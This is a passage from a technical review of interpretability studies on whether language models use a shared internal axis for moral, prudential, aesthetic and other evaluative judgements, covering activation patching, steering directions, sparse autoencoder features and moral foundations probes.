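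The price results also fit this explanation poorly. People don't usually call a watch good because it costs a lot, and "expensive" is often a complaint. If shared uses of "good" caused the leakage, it should be weaker for price than for grammar. It was stronger in several models, although this might be because the price prompt was less clear.

Price estimates can also change with context when there is no moral difference. In *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to price a necklace that had cost $2.43. Given only a written description, all six gave estimates 2.2 to 3.9 times as high when the wearer was in formal clothes as when the wearer was dressed casually in a recycling yard. The study had only six to ten usable answers per model for each description, and the descriptions differed in a few other details, such as the earrings.

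Claude Fable 5, one of the six models and much newer than those with the strongest moral leakage, gave estimates 2.4 times as high for the formal setting. People in formal clothes often do wear more expensive jewellery, so this difference needn't be a mistake or involve a shared axis of value. The necklace also had no brand, which left the models little else to base an estimate on. Most of the objects in *Value Entanglement* have a named maker and product model, which gives a capable language model enough information to ignore the action beside them.

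## Evidence from interventions on moral and non-moral judgements

Grammar and price have little to do with morality, but moral content affects some models' ratings of them. Manners, prudence and workmanship are closer to morality because they are also standards for judging what people do. In a November 2026 study, Liga and colleagues compared these standards with morality in 14 open models, both measuring and altering the models' internal activity. The study is the strongest causal evidence so far that models use largely the same components to judge conduct by different standards.

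### Pairs that differ by one standard

Given "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a model may predict "justified" or "wrong". A component that affects this prediction might respond to moral content, to any judgement of conduct, or only to the word "morally". Most earlier studies couldn't distinguish these possibilities because they compared moral statements with immoral or neutral ones. Of the studies of models' internal workings that Liga and colleagues cite, only *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also looks at another kind of norm. It steers models along directions for separate moral concerns.

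Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens. In each pair, one phrase is better than the other by a particular standard.

| Kind of pair | Better / worse version | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground | 80 |
| Prudential (the person's own interests) | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip | 37 |
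| Etiquette | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party | 22 |
| Aesthetic | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion | 24 |
| Epistemic (quality of reasoning or evidence) | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |
| Descriptive | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought | 40 |

Five annotators, who didn't know the intended categories, chose the better version of each pair and rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference involved each standard. The researchers kept the 227 of 242 pairs on which at least four annotators agreed with the intended answers. The moral pairs averaged 2.8 for morality, and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2.

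The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Each phrase appeared in prompts that ended in either "is morally" or just "is". The prompts began with two example sentences, which called a sunny day good and a flat tyre bad, so that the models would continue with an evaluative word. The score was the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "good" and "acceptable", minus that of 14 negative ones, such as "bad" and "wrong". The gap is the better version's score minus the worse version's, and it measures how much more positively the model evaluates the better version.

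### The same attention heads for every norm

To find which attention heads produce the gap, the researchers used activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe this as overwriting some of a model's internal activity with activity saved from a run on a different input, then observing how the output changes. Here, the model read about someone mocking a child while the researchers replaced one head's output with its output from the version in which the person comforts the child. If the score rose, that head carried information that affects the verdict.

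The size of a head's effect is misleading by itself. In Llama 3.2 1B, 98 per cent of the heads had larger effects on a first set of moral pairs than on descriptive controls, because the moral prompts produced larger effects throughout the model. Liga and colleagues therefore divided each head's effect by the total for all heads on the same pair. For example, if copying one head moves the score by 0.03 and the effects of all heads add up to 0.60, that head's share is 5 per cent.

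The ten heads tested in each model had been chosen using 73 other moral pairs. If these heads specialised in morality, they should contribute a larger share of the verdict on the new moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio of the moral share to the non-moral share was 1.00 (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without it, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads contributed slightly less to moral verdicts than to the others. Even without the word "morally", the ten heads had four to five times the share of ten random heads, so their contribution doesn't depend on that word.

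This result is more convincing because the researchers chose heads that did well on one set of moral pairs. Such heads would tend to favour other moral pairs slightly, even if they had no special role in morality, but these showed no such preference. Different metrics and methods of activation patching can lead to different conclusions (*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, 2023), but the ratio stayed between 0.86 and 1.12 when Liga and colleagues tried other scores, other sets of heads and copying in the opposite direction.

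Patching shows that a head can change the verdict, but the model might still reach its verdict without that head. In a second test, the researchers replaced the ten heads' outputs with their averages over all prompts. With "morally" in the prompt, the gap typically shrank by 23 per cent for moral pairs and 28 per cent for pairs about other norms. Without the word, the figures were 18 and 21 per cent. Removing ten random heads usually shrank the gap by about 1 per cent.

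Removing the heads also affected scores for 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a public collection of scenarios labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The difference in score between the two groups fell by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for random heads. The models still ranked the scenarios fairly well. With one of the prompts, the chance of scoring a random acceptable scenario above a random unacceptable one fell only from 90 to 86 per cent. The ten heads therefore affect how strongly a model favours acceptable conduct more than its ability to distinguish it from unacceptable conduct, which must depend heavily on other components.

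Despite their equal shares, the heads may represent different kinds of goodness differently, because a single head can write moral information in one direction and aesthetic information in another. A classifier identified the relevant standard from the ten heads' combined output 83 per cent of the time, but it did equally well with random heads.

### Bad conduct and bad luck

The ten heads' share was about a fifth larger on pairs about other norms than on descriptive pairs. This might be because the heads respond especially to praise and blame, or because the descriptive pairs are all about things, such as harvests and strawberries, while the other pairs are about people. To separate these explanations, Liga and colleagues wrote new pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is in question, such as winning or losing a raffle at a village fair.

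Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on 58 of these luck pairs as on pairs about other norms, with a ratio of 1.00 (0.92 to 1.09). The apparent effect of judging conduct therefore came from using phrases about people. With "morally" in the prompt, the heads had an 11 per cent larger share on pairs about other norms than on luck pairs, possibly because "morally" reads oddly after a phrase about something like a raffle.

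The attention heads that contribute to a model's negative judgements of mockery also contribute to its negative judgements of bad luck, such as losing a raffle. Losing a raffle is unfortunate but not blameworthy, much as "homeless" is negative without being a criticism. The heads therefore seem to handle valence in general, which makes them poor evidence for an axis shared by thin and thick words but not by value-associated words such as "homeless".

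There are two reasons for caution about the luck pairs. Three language models, rather than the human annotators, checked them. The researchers also tested them only after the two example sentences, which encourage the model to call pleasant things good and unpleasant things bad. When the prompt was just the phrase followed by "is", without the examples, removing the heads reduced the gap by 24 per cent for moral norms and 22 per cent for other norms, but that test did not include the luck pairs.

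### A shared direction for verdicts

Liga and colleagues also used the difference of means to find polarity directions in the hidden states at the end of the prompt, keeping half the pairs for testing. Three quarters of the way through the layers, the directions from moral pairs and from pairs about other norms had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94, depending on the model and prompt.

These cosines compare averages of about 40 moral pairs and 53 pairs about other norms, so they overstate how closely single pairs agree. If the pairs have nothing else in common, the shared fraction of a single pair, calculated with the formula for two averages, ranges from about 0.05 for a cosine of 0.72 to about 0.26 for a cosine of 0.94. The upper end is similar to what Du and colleagues measured for everyday events.

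The true fraction could be higher if the pairs within each group also share something specific to that group. For example, if this group-specific part made up 10 per cent of each difference's squared length, a fraction of 0.3 shared across groups would give a cosine of only about 0.73, close to the lowest value in the study. Cosines between individual pairs would help distinguish these possibilities, but the paper reports only cosines between averages.

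Adding a polarity direction to the hidden state changed every kind of verdict in all 14 models. One step along it raised the scores of both versions of a pair by 40 to 240 per cent of the gap, whether the pair was moral, about another norm or descriptive. The paper gives inconsistent accounts of how this direction was computed. Its main text mentions only the pairs about other norms, but its appendix describes an average over these and the moral pairs. If the appendix is right, the effect on moral verdicts doesn't show transfer from other norms to morality. The effect on descriptive verdicts shows transfer either way, because no descriptive pairs were used to compute the direction.

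The study summarises steering by its average effect, which can hide failures on individual examples. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested directions that had the intended effect on average but moved 29 to 43 per cent of examples the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works better when the individual differences are similar to their average. If the shared fraction for moral pairs is really near 5 per cent, a direction that raises the average moral score might have little effect on some pairs.

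Liga and colleagues also derived a direction from the answer words themselves, using the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates which words a model is about to produce by treating its remaining layers as a linear calculation. It also shows which way the hidden state must move to make particular words more likely. Reversing the direction that runs from the negative answer words to the positive ones eliminated most or all of the preference for better versions in five of the eight models they tested, and part of it in the other three. This connects words like "good" and "wrong" to verdicts about mockery, forgotten tents and harvests. However, the connection is partly built in, because the experiment measured verdicts by the probability of the same words used to define the direction.

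### What stays specific to morality

The models use shared components to produce a verdict, but their outputs can also distinguish which standard applies. Liga and colleagues gave the models phrases ending in "is a matter of" and compared the probabilities of words for the five standards, such as "morality", "safety" and "manners". With five example sentences to introduce the vocabulary, each model's top-ranked standard matched the annotators' for 81 to 92 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance.

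The models also represented the standard when the prompt didn't mention it. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the lens could distinguish moral pairs from pairs about other norms using the hidden state just before the verdict. The researchers then removed the direction that separates words for morality from words for the other standards, or swapped it for the direction of the safety words. Without "morally" in the prompt, this weakened the preference for the better version of moral pairs by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models. Preferences on the other pairs fell by less or not at all. This small effect can't come from choosing the direction to suit the test pairs, because the direction was derived from vocabulary.

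Adding a topic direction to the models' hidden states instead made the models more likely to describe any phrase as a matter of morality. The researchers computed this direction by subtracting the average hidden state for phrases about other norms from the average for moral phrases. When the prompt asked for a verdict without the word "morally", adding the direction lowered the scores of every kind of pair, by 5 to 51 per cent of the gap per step. The topic direction also pointed partly towards the bad end of the polarity direction, with cosines of −0.01 to −0.47. The moral phrases mention things like theft and crying children, so the topic direction may partly represent unpleasantness.

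Changing the activity of a few hundred neurons had a similarly small effect. Liga and colleagues selected neurons that responded differently to moral pairs and to pairs about other norms, then set their activity to its average. When the prompt left out "morally", the moral gap fell by 5 to 9 per cent in four Llama models, while the gap for other norms changed by 2 per cent or less.

These neurons might simply respond to harsh words such as "mocking". To check this, the researchers wrote 73 pairs whose versions differ only in words with no valence of their own, such as "with" and "without" or a number. In two models, removing the neurons still had a specifically moral effect when measured relative to the gap. In Llama 3.2 1B, the moral gap fell by 6 per cent, while the gap for other norms rose by 1 per cent. The valence of the edited words therefore can't explain the whole effect. The researchers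 didn't test the ten heads or the shared direction with these pairs, so it is unclear how much those depend on pleasant and unpleasant words.

Another set of pairs kept the situation fixed and changed only who would suffer. In one pair, a driver sets off without fastening a child's seatbelt in the moral version and without fastening their own in the prudential version. Removing the neurons from Llama 3.2 1B reduced the gap by 5.9 per cent for the moral versions and 5.4 per cent for the prudential ones. The neurons therefore seem to respond to the situation, such as the danger of driving without a seatbelt, more than to the moral standard.

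The models sometimes treated harm to others as worse than harm to oneself. Their preference was stronger for the moral version in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and weaker in none. A separate moral axis could cause this, but so could a single axis that receives information about who gets hurt. Even a component that affects only moral verdicts may be supplying information about the case rather than a moral evaluation.

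### Features that follow the word "morally"

Studies of models' internal workings often use sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers try to work out what each feature represents. If a dictionary had separate features for moral goodness and good manners, that might suggest separate evaluative axes.

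Liga and colleagues searched 14 dictionaries, covering seven of their models, and found 37 to 222 features in each that distinguished moral pairs from neutral ones. But the moral prompts ended in "is morally" and most of the neutral ones in "is typically". For one dictionary, the researchers swapped the endings:

| Prompt | Average activation of the "moral" features |
|---|---|
| Moral phrase with "morally" | 0.150 |
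| Moral phrase with "typically" | 0.007 |
| Neutral phrase with "morally" | 0.096 |
| Neutral phrase with its original ending | 0.001 |

The features' activation depended mostly on the last word of the prompt. When that word was "morally", descriptive phrases in the new pairs, such as the one about the harvest, activated the features 70 to 99 per cent as strongly as moral phrases did. "Ethically" activated them about four fifths as strongly as "morally" did, and "socially" about half as strongly.

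In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with features that supposedly represent reasoning. Across 22 combinations of models, layers and datasets, between 45 and 90 per cent of the candidate features became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning. They attribute this to training, which penalises a dictionary for using many features at once. The dictionary can represent a recurring word like "wait" with one feature, but representing the many ways of expressing a line of reasoning would take many small contributions, each penalised.

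Dictionaries trained on longer stretches of text instead of single tokens may do better. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), one such dictionary detected 66 per cent of passages in which the writer reconsiders an earlier step, even after the researchers had removed cue words such as "wait". Dictionaries trained on single tokens detected under 5 per cent.

The dictionaries that Liga and colleagues used also captured little of the difference between the better and worse versions of a pair. When the prompt included "morally", 13 of the 14 dictionaries reproduced that difference less accurately than an assumption of no difference would have. The dictionaries might therefore miss a moral axis that the model has.

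Labels on individual neurons have similar limits. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) used automatically generated descriptions to identify neurons related to ethics, which made up about 5 per cent of the neurons their software listed for moral prompts. They point out that this share doesn't measure how much ethics matters to the answer, since neurons with other labels may contribute to moral reasoning and a neuron with an ethical label may have little effect.

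### From "mocking" to "wrong"

Liga and colleagues varied some thick words, such as "mocking" and "comforting", although they didn't choose them for being thick. Other words they varied, such as "greeting" and "avoiding", mainly describe. They didn't compare thick adjectives such as "cruel", "generous" and "brave" with thin ones, and they measured the shared direction at the end of the prompt instead of at the thick word.

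By that point, the model is about to produce an answer, and the same 28 answer words apply to every phrase. "Mocking a crying child" and "hacking the hedges" both have to lead to words such as "bad" or "wrong", so the directions should agree to some extent.

The two phrases could be much less alike earlier in the model. For moral and other norms, the hidden states at the edited words accounted for half of the gap only until about a quarter of the way through the layers. The hidden state at the final position first accounted for half of the gap about halfway through the layers, or two thirds of the way through when the prompt included "morally". "Mocking" could therefore have its own evaluative part in the early layers that later becomes a general verdict.

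The score would also miss an evaluation that general words can't express. A few of its 28 words are arguably thick, such as "foolish", "sensible" and "unjust", but most are thin. If the model's response to mockery made "cruel" more likely than "dishonest", the score wouldn't reflect that. The experiments are good evidence for the use claim, that a model draws on something shared when it gives a thin verdict, but they can't show that this shared part contains all the evaluation in "mocking".

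Results were weaker when the answer was not an evaluative word. Liga and colleagues labelled the two versions of each pair A and B and asked the models to choose one. Removing the ten heads typically reduced the preference for the better version by 24 per cent for moral pairs and 21 per cent for other norms, compared with 5 and 7 per cent for random heads. But the ten heads had a larger effect than any of 20 random sets in only six of the 14 models for moral pairs, and in seven for other norms. In two models, removing them made the preference stronger.

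As a control, the researchers asked which option contained a particular word, a question that needs no evaluation. For moral pairs, removing the heads reduced the preference for the correct option on this question by 7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for random heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, the reduction was 44 per cent when the model chose between the versions and 15 per cent when it identified which one contained a word, so in that model the heads seem to contribute to evaluation even when the answer is just a letter. In Gemma 2B and Qwen2.5 3B, removing the heads destroyed performance on both questions, so those results don't show whether the heads contribute to evaluation in particular.

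## Evidence from separate probes for harm, fairness, loyalty and other moral concerns

According to Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham helped develop, moral judgements draw on a few separate concerns, or foundations. Each pairs a virtue with a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity (or purity) and degradation. Some versions add liberty and oppression.

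These categories are the closest thing in language model research to families of thick concepts. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples from a dictionary based on the theory, which lists "generosity" and "compassion" under care, "unjust" and "cheat" under the vice opposed to fairness, and "disloyal" and "treason" under the one opposed to loyalty. The fit is loose because the lists also include "injured", "enemy" and "follower", which don't praise or blame anyone.

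### Six probes with a small part in common

Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes on OLMo-2 1B, one for each moral foundation, including liberty. Each probe learned to separate 32 sentences about its foundation from 32 neutral sentences matched for length, structure and topic. Every pair of the six directions had a positive cosine, and the average ranged from 0.22 to 0.27 depending on the layer. The average for the matched non-moral probes described earlier was 0.013.

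The method doesn't create this overlap by itself, because the average was only 0.06 before the model was trained. It rose to 0.34 after 5,000 training steps and then gradually fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. A larger OLMo model gave similar results to the fully trained small one, with averages of 0.19 to 0.24.

These models therefore represent something that sentences about different moral concerns have in common. Reblitz-Richardson cautions that it might be emotional charge, since moral statements tend to stir people's feelings. The non-moral probes can't rule this out because only one of the six, sentiment, was about emotion, so it couldn't be compared with another emotional probe. The others covered formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The six properties also have little to do with one another, whereas harm, cheating and betrayal are all ways of treating people badly. Probes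 for several kinds of blameless misfortune, such as illness, bad weather and lost luggage, would make a stricter comparison.

The paper doesn't report how many of the moral sentences describe good acts and how many bad ones. The common part could be badness if most describe wrongdoing, but it is more likely to be moral relevance or emotional intensity if the two kinds are balanced.

The directions look fairly stable from the seventh layer on. In Reblitz-Richardson's resampling test, the refitted directions had an average cosine of about 0.8 or more with the originals. But the resamples reuse the same sentences, and directions computed from different material agreed less. A test in the 7-billion-parameter model used the difference of means to compute two directions for each foundation, one from the original sentences and one from a standard set of short moral scenarios, with five scenarios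 per foundation. The two directions had a cosine of 0.17 for loyalty and 0.07 for authority, and no foundation's cosine exceeded 0.21.

By contrast, directions for *different* foundations within the same set of material had an average cosine of 0.41 in one set and 0.62 in the other, at the layer chosen for display. The loyalty direction from one set was therefore more similar to the fairness direction from that set than to the loyalty direction from the other. Five scenarios is a very small sample, and comparing every foundation with the same neutral sentences raises the cosines within a set. Even so, some of what the six directions share may come from how a particular set of moral sentences was written.

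Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on moral dilemmas, such as a nurse giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. On average, the directions for the two concerns in conflict accounted for only 12 per cent of the squared length of a dilemma's direction at its best layer, compared with 4 per cent for unrelated pairs of concerns. Part of the remainder probably reflects a similar effect of style, since the dilemmas were stories rather than short statements.

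### One concern against another

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues studied 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each of the five main moral foundations, and about 200 more that describe breaches of social convention. In one moral scenario, a man snickers at a cancer patient's bald head. To get a vector for care, they averaged the model's hidden states over the care scenarios and subtracted the average for either the other foundations or the breaches of convention.

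They then tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In the seven models without instruction training, at the layer that separated the posts best, posts about a given concern scored 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations higher on its vector than non-moral posts did. Even there, the separation was modest. In the median model, a random post about authority outscored a random non-moral post 61 per cent of the time, and a random post about loyalty 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

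In some layers the vectors pointed the wrong way. In Llama 3.1 8B, this happened in 33 per cent of cases before instruction training and 4 per cent afterwards. Instruction training also increased the separation for care in that model by 0.35, but reduced separation for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B.

Some moral foundations were much closer together than others. Yu and colleagues measured how well the vector between two foundations separated posts about one from posts about the other. Loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in every model, with separations of 0.06 to 0.27. Sanctity was distinct from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12.

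The six OLMo probes show much the same pattern, despite using different texts and a different method. In the eighth layer, loyalty and authority were the closest pair, fairness was slightly closer to authority than to care, and care and sanctity had the lowest average cosines with the rest. Several correlated axes would likely produce an uneven pattern like this, but so could subject matter alone, since loyalty and authority both involve groups and institutions.

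The features that Yu and colleagues found in sparse autoencoders also seem to correspond to topics. They took the ten features closest to each foundation's vector and asked GPT-5.1 to describe the web texts that activated them most, and human experts then checked the descriptions. One feature assigned to care responds to accounts of extreme suffering, and another responds to practical advice on health and safety. A direction from cruelty to kindness should separate accounts of suffering from advice on how to prevent it, but features for both are among the closest to the care vector. One feature assigned to authority responds to job titles containing "assistant".

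Steering with the vectors changed how models answered a questionnaire about moral values. Adding a foundation's vector raised the model's score for that foundation, and subtracting it lowered the score. At the layer where steering worked best, the score changed almost linearly with steering strength for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. Adding the ten sparse features had a larger effect than adding the full vector in 17 of 20 comparisons.

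The questionnaire measures how much importance a model's answers give to a concern such as loyalty. A model's loyalty score could rise without any change in its answers about whether betrayal is wrong. Yu and colleagues similarly say that the vectors measured against social conventions represent the presence of a moral concern.

### Why separate directions are compatible with a common one

These results need not conflict with the high cosines that Liga and colleagues found between moral verdicts and verdicts by other standards. Liga and colleagues measured polarity directions, whereas the foundation studies measured topic directions, which separate moral text from neutral text or one moral concern from another.

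Contrasting the foundations with one another also removes whatever they share. Suppose a model represents every violation as the sum of a common "bad" vector, b, and a vector for its subject, such as t₁ for harm and t₂ for cheating. The difference between harm and cheating is then

(b + t₁) − (b + t₂) = t₁ − t₂

so the badness disappears, however large it was. The same happens when the average of the other four foundations is subtracted from harm.

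The choice of contrast changes how similar the foundations appear, even within the same model. If the five subject vectors have equal lengths and are all at right angles, subtracting from each the average of the other four gives directions with a cosine of −0.25 between any two foundations. Subtracting a shared neutral vector instead can give 0.5, as in the earlier example, even if none of the vectors encodes badness.

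Yu and colleagues conclude that their results support theories that morality involves several concerns over theories that reduce it to harm. The separate directions show that models distinguish these concerns, but a model could still have a common representation of wrongdoing, because contrasting one concern with another would cancel what they share.

Comparing moral violations with breaches of convention cancels less of any general sense of badness, since harming someone is usually worse than breaking a convention. Yu and colleagues scored the sentiment of the scenarios' wording and found no consistent negative shift. Scenarios about loyalty were worded more positively than those about convention, and scenarios about authority more negatively. This makes a shared effect of negative words less likely, but it doesn't rule out a shared representation of wrongness, because a writer can describe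 a betrayal in cheerful words.

*Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* (Karami, Zandi and Hatami, 2025) reports orthogonal dimensions for individual moral foundations. This evidence for separate axes also needs care, because the dimensions come from partial least squares correlation, a method that makes them orthogonal by design.

### From vice to virtue within each foundation

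To test whether the moral foundations share a good-versus-bad direction, one could subtract cheating from fairness and betrayal from loyalty, then compare the two differences. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) come close to this test in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*. They used crowd-sourced judgements of everyday actions to build a prototype, or typical hidden state, for each of the ten virtues and vices in 23 models. They subtracted the average hidden state across all the actions before comparing the prototypes.

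They then calculated the cosine between the virtue and the vice in each foundation. The last column below is derived from that cosine. If two vectors have the same length, their difference accounts for (1 − cosine)/2 of their squared length, and what they have in common accounts for the rest.

| Foundation | Average cosine of virtue and vice | Models with a positive cosine | Share due to the difference |
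|---|---|---|---|
| Authority–subversion | 0.65 | 21 of 23 | 18% |
| Care–harm | 0.31 | 18 of 23 | 35% |
| Fairness–cheating | −0.29 | 4 of 23 | 65% |
| Loyalty–betrayal | −0.56 | 2 of 23 | 78% |
| Sanctity–degradation | −0.75 | 0 of 23 | 88% |

Li and colleagues interpret the positive cosines as a failure to separate virtue from vice. A simpler explanation is that helping an injured person and injuring someone involve many of the same things, and this shared subject matter affects the cosines more than the difference in evaluation does. Their own results support this explanation, since linear probes trained to predict people's judgements recovered care/harm more easily than any other foundation, even though the care and harm prototypes overlapped in most models.

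A strongly negative cosine doesn't guarantee a large evaluative difference, because virtuous and degrading acts may also differ in subject. Even if virtue and vice were exact opposites in all five foundations, the five differences could still be at right angles to one another, as north–south is to east–west.

Other studies build the directions needed for such a comparison, but use them for other purposes. *The Straight and Narrow* (2026) computes vectors from the contrast between vice and virtue in English and Chinese, and steers models with them. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines an axis for each foundation from virtue and vice words, then scores how models justify their moral judgements.

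An older study does contain enough information for the comparison. In *Morality is Non-Binary*, Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) trained a sentence-embedding model, which doesn't generate text, on about 31,600 tweets that people had labelled with the ten virtues and vices. The training pulled tweets with the same labels together and pushed tweets apart if their labels were opposites, such as care and harm, or belonged to different foundations.

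After training, virtues resembled other virtues and vices resembled other vices, even across foundations. The same was true of words from a moral dictionary that the model hadn't been trained on. Park and colleagues report the average cosine between the words in each pair of categories:

| | Loyalty | Betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.330 | 0.278 |
| Cheating | 0.246 | 0.459 |

These averages are also the dot products of the categories' average vectors, once each word's vector has a length of 1. The dot product of the two differences is therefore

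(fairness − cheating) · (loyalty − betrayal) = 0.330 − 0.278 − 0.246 + 0.459 = 0.265

The paper's other averages give lengths of 0.63 and 0.62 for the two differences. Dividing their dot product by both lengths gives a cosine of 0.67, so in this model fairness minus cheating points largely the same way as loyalty minus betrayal. The same calculation gives 0.70 for fairness and purity, but only 0.49 for care and fairness.

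Like other averages, these figures make individual words look more alike than they are. For single pairs of words, the cosine falls from 0.67 to about 0.19, close to the shared fraction Du and colleagues measured for everyday events.

The model's training is a more serious limitation. It did not directly reward similarity between virtues of different foundations, but some tweets had several labels, which could have made those virtues more similar. Subject matter also contributed. Park and colleagues found that tweets about care and purity often mentioned God, particularly after Hurricane Sandy, while tweets about betrayal and subversion often mentioned Obama and protests. A direction from vice to virtue could therefore partly reflect a difference in topic, from politics to disaster relief.

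Without the human labels, neither the original embedding model nor a version trained on the unlabelled tweets produced meaningful similarities between the categories. In the original model, the dictionary words did fit best into two groups, which Park and colleagues connect to earlier evidence that such models distinguish what one should do from what one shouldn't. But the groups were barely separated, scoring 0.07 on a measure that runs from −1 to 1.

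The study therefore shows that an embedding model can learn a partly shared direction from vice to virtue, but not that current language models have one. It also doesn't show whether thin words like "good" and "wrong" lie along that direction, because none of the ten categories covers them.

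## Whether the shared axis represents goodness, agreement or preference

A direction that separates good acts from bad ones may represent agreement, preference or confidence rather than goodness. A model trained as a helpful assistant usually agrees that cruelty is wrong and prefers harmless tasks to harmful ones, and it may also be more confident when doing the harmless ones. An axis for any of these could therefore rank most acts in nearly the same order as an axis for goodness. Researchers can distinguish the axes by testing unusual cases where the rankings should differ, such as a true statement about a massacre or a speaker who enjoys cruelty.

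### One axis for opinions, words and alphabetical order

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed 175 statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They chose 134 of these to roughly balance support and opposition. Their "judgment axis" was the first principal component of the model's hidden states just before it answered. At layer 28 of 48, this axis accounted for 26.3 per cent of the variance and correlated at 0.892 with the model's choices, while no other component's correlation reached 0.3.

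They then built a valence axis in the same way by asking the model to classify 80 words as positive or negative, and a truth axis by asking it whether statements such as "'a' comes before 'b'" were right or wrong. The words' positions on the judgment and valence axes correlated at 0.964, and the statements' positions on the judgment and truth axes correlated at 0.995. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model represents what is good and what is true along one dimension, which they call the valence-assent axis.

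But as in the invented example of moral and grammatical value, positions on two axes can be highly correlated even when the axes point in quite different directions. Lu and colleagues compared the axes themselves and found a similarity of 0.556 for valence and 0.640 for truth. These are correlations between the lists of numbers that make up the axes, and they are close to cosines if each list averages about zero. Squaring them gives shared fractions of about 31 and 41 per cent.

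To see how both results can be true, let c be the cosine between the judgment and valence axes. The judgment axis then has a part of length c along the valence axis and a part of length √(1 − c²) at right angles to it. Suppose the words' positions spread k times as widely along the valence axis as along that second part. The two sets of positions are uncorrelated, because the valence axis is the first principal component of these same hidden states. The words' positions on the two axes therefore have a correlation of

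ck / √(c²k² + 1 − c²)

With c = 0.556 and k = 5, this is 0.96. We should expect a large k here because the model is about to answer "Positive" or "Negative", which probably splits its hidden states into two widely separated groups. Any axis that runs partly along the gap between the groups will sort the words in much the same way.

The same thing happens in the other models that Lu and colleagues tested:

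| Model | Valence: correlation of positions | Valence: similarity of axes | Truth: correlation of positions | Truth: similarity of axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.991 | 0.617 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.873 | 0.327 | 0.947 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.992 | 0.684 | 0.989 | 0.660 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.985 | 0.555 | 0.741 | 0.382 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.993 | 0.677 | 0.950 | 0.511 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.964 | 0.556 | 0.995 | 0.640 |
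| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.861 | 0.473 | 0.994 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.950 | 0.595 | 0.988 | 0.606 |

All these similarities are far above chance, so the axes have something in common. In most cases, though, more than half of each axis's squared length is perpendicular to the axis it is compared with.

### Whether the axis encodes the coming answer

The axes could be similar because each reflects whether the model is about to answer "yes". In all three tasks, Lu and colleagues measured the hidden state just before the model chose between an affirmative answer (support, positive, right) and a negative one.

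Their controls exclude the simplest versions of this explanation. The researchers found the axis using the answer letters A and B, but steering along it also changed how the model classified news headlines with the letters M and N and how it rated them from 0 to 9. The axis therefore can't represent one particular answer token. In the published prompts, A always means support and M always means positive, so the letter tasks alone wouldn't rule out a bias towards the first option. A test with pairs of words does rule it out. The model saw a meaningless string of Xs and chose between two words, which appeared in both orders. Steering had a strong effect on 80 valenced pairs and no significant effect on 20 neutral ones, such as banana and apple.

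The valenced pairs mix thin and thick words. They include good–evil, kind–cruel, honest–deceptive and loyal–treacherous, but also correct–incorrect and support–oppose. The paper reports only one overall effect for the 80 pairs. An agreement axis might affect "support" much more than "kind", and the average would not show that difference.

Lu and colleagues didn't include reversed questions, such as "Is this wrong?", where answering yes would express disapproval. Their truth task also used "right" and "wrong" as answers. These words have moral as well as factual meanings, which may partly explain why the truth axis resembles the judgment axis.

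Some results suggest that the shared axis represents agreement rather than goodness. Without steering, Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered that "ice" does not come before "house" in the alphabet. With the strongest positive steering, it answered "right" to the same claim, even though it had just written that "h" is earlier than "i". The order of these words is neither good nor bad, so it is hard to see why an axis for goodness would affect the answer.

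The axis also tends to follow the model's answers more closely than the facts. Qwen2.5-3B got only 69 per cent of the alphabet questions right. Positions on the judgment axis separated the statements the model accepted from those it rejected almost perfectly, with a score of 0.999, where 0.5 is chance, but separated true statements from false ones with a score of only 0.719. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, the axis followed the truth more closely (0.999) than the model's own answers (0.938). At least in that model, the axis must reflect more than the answer the model is about to give.

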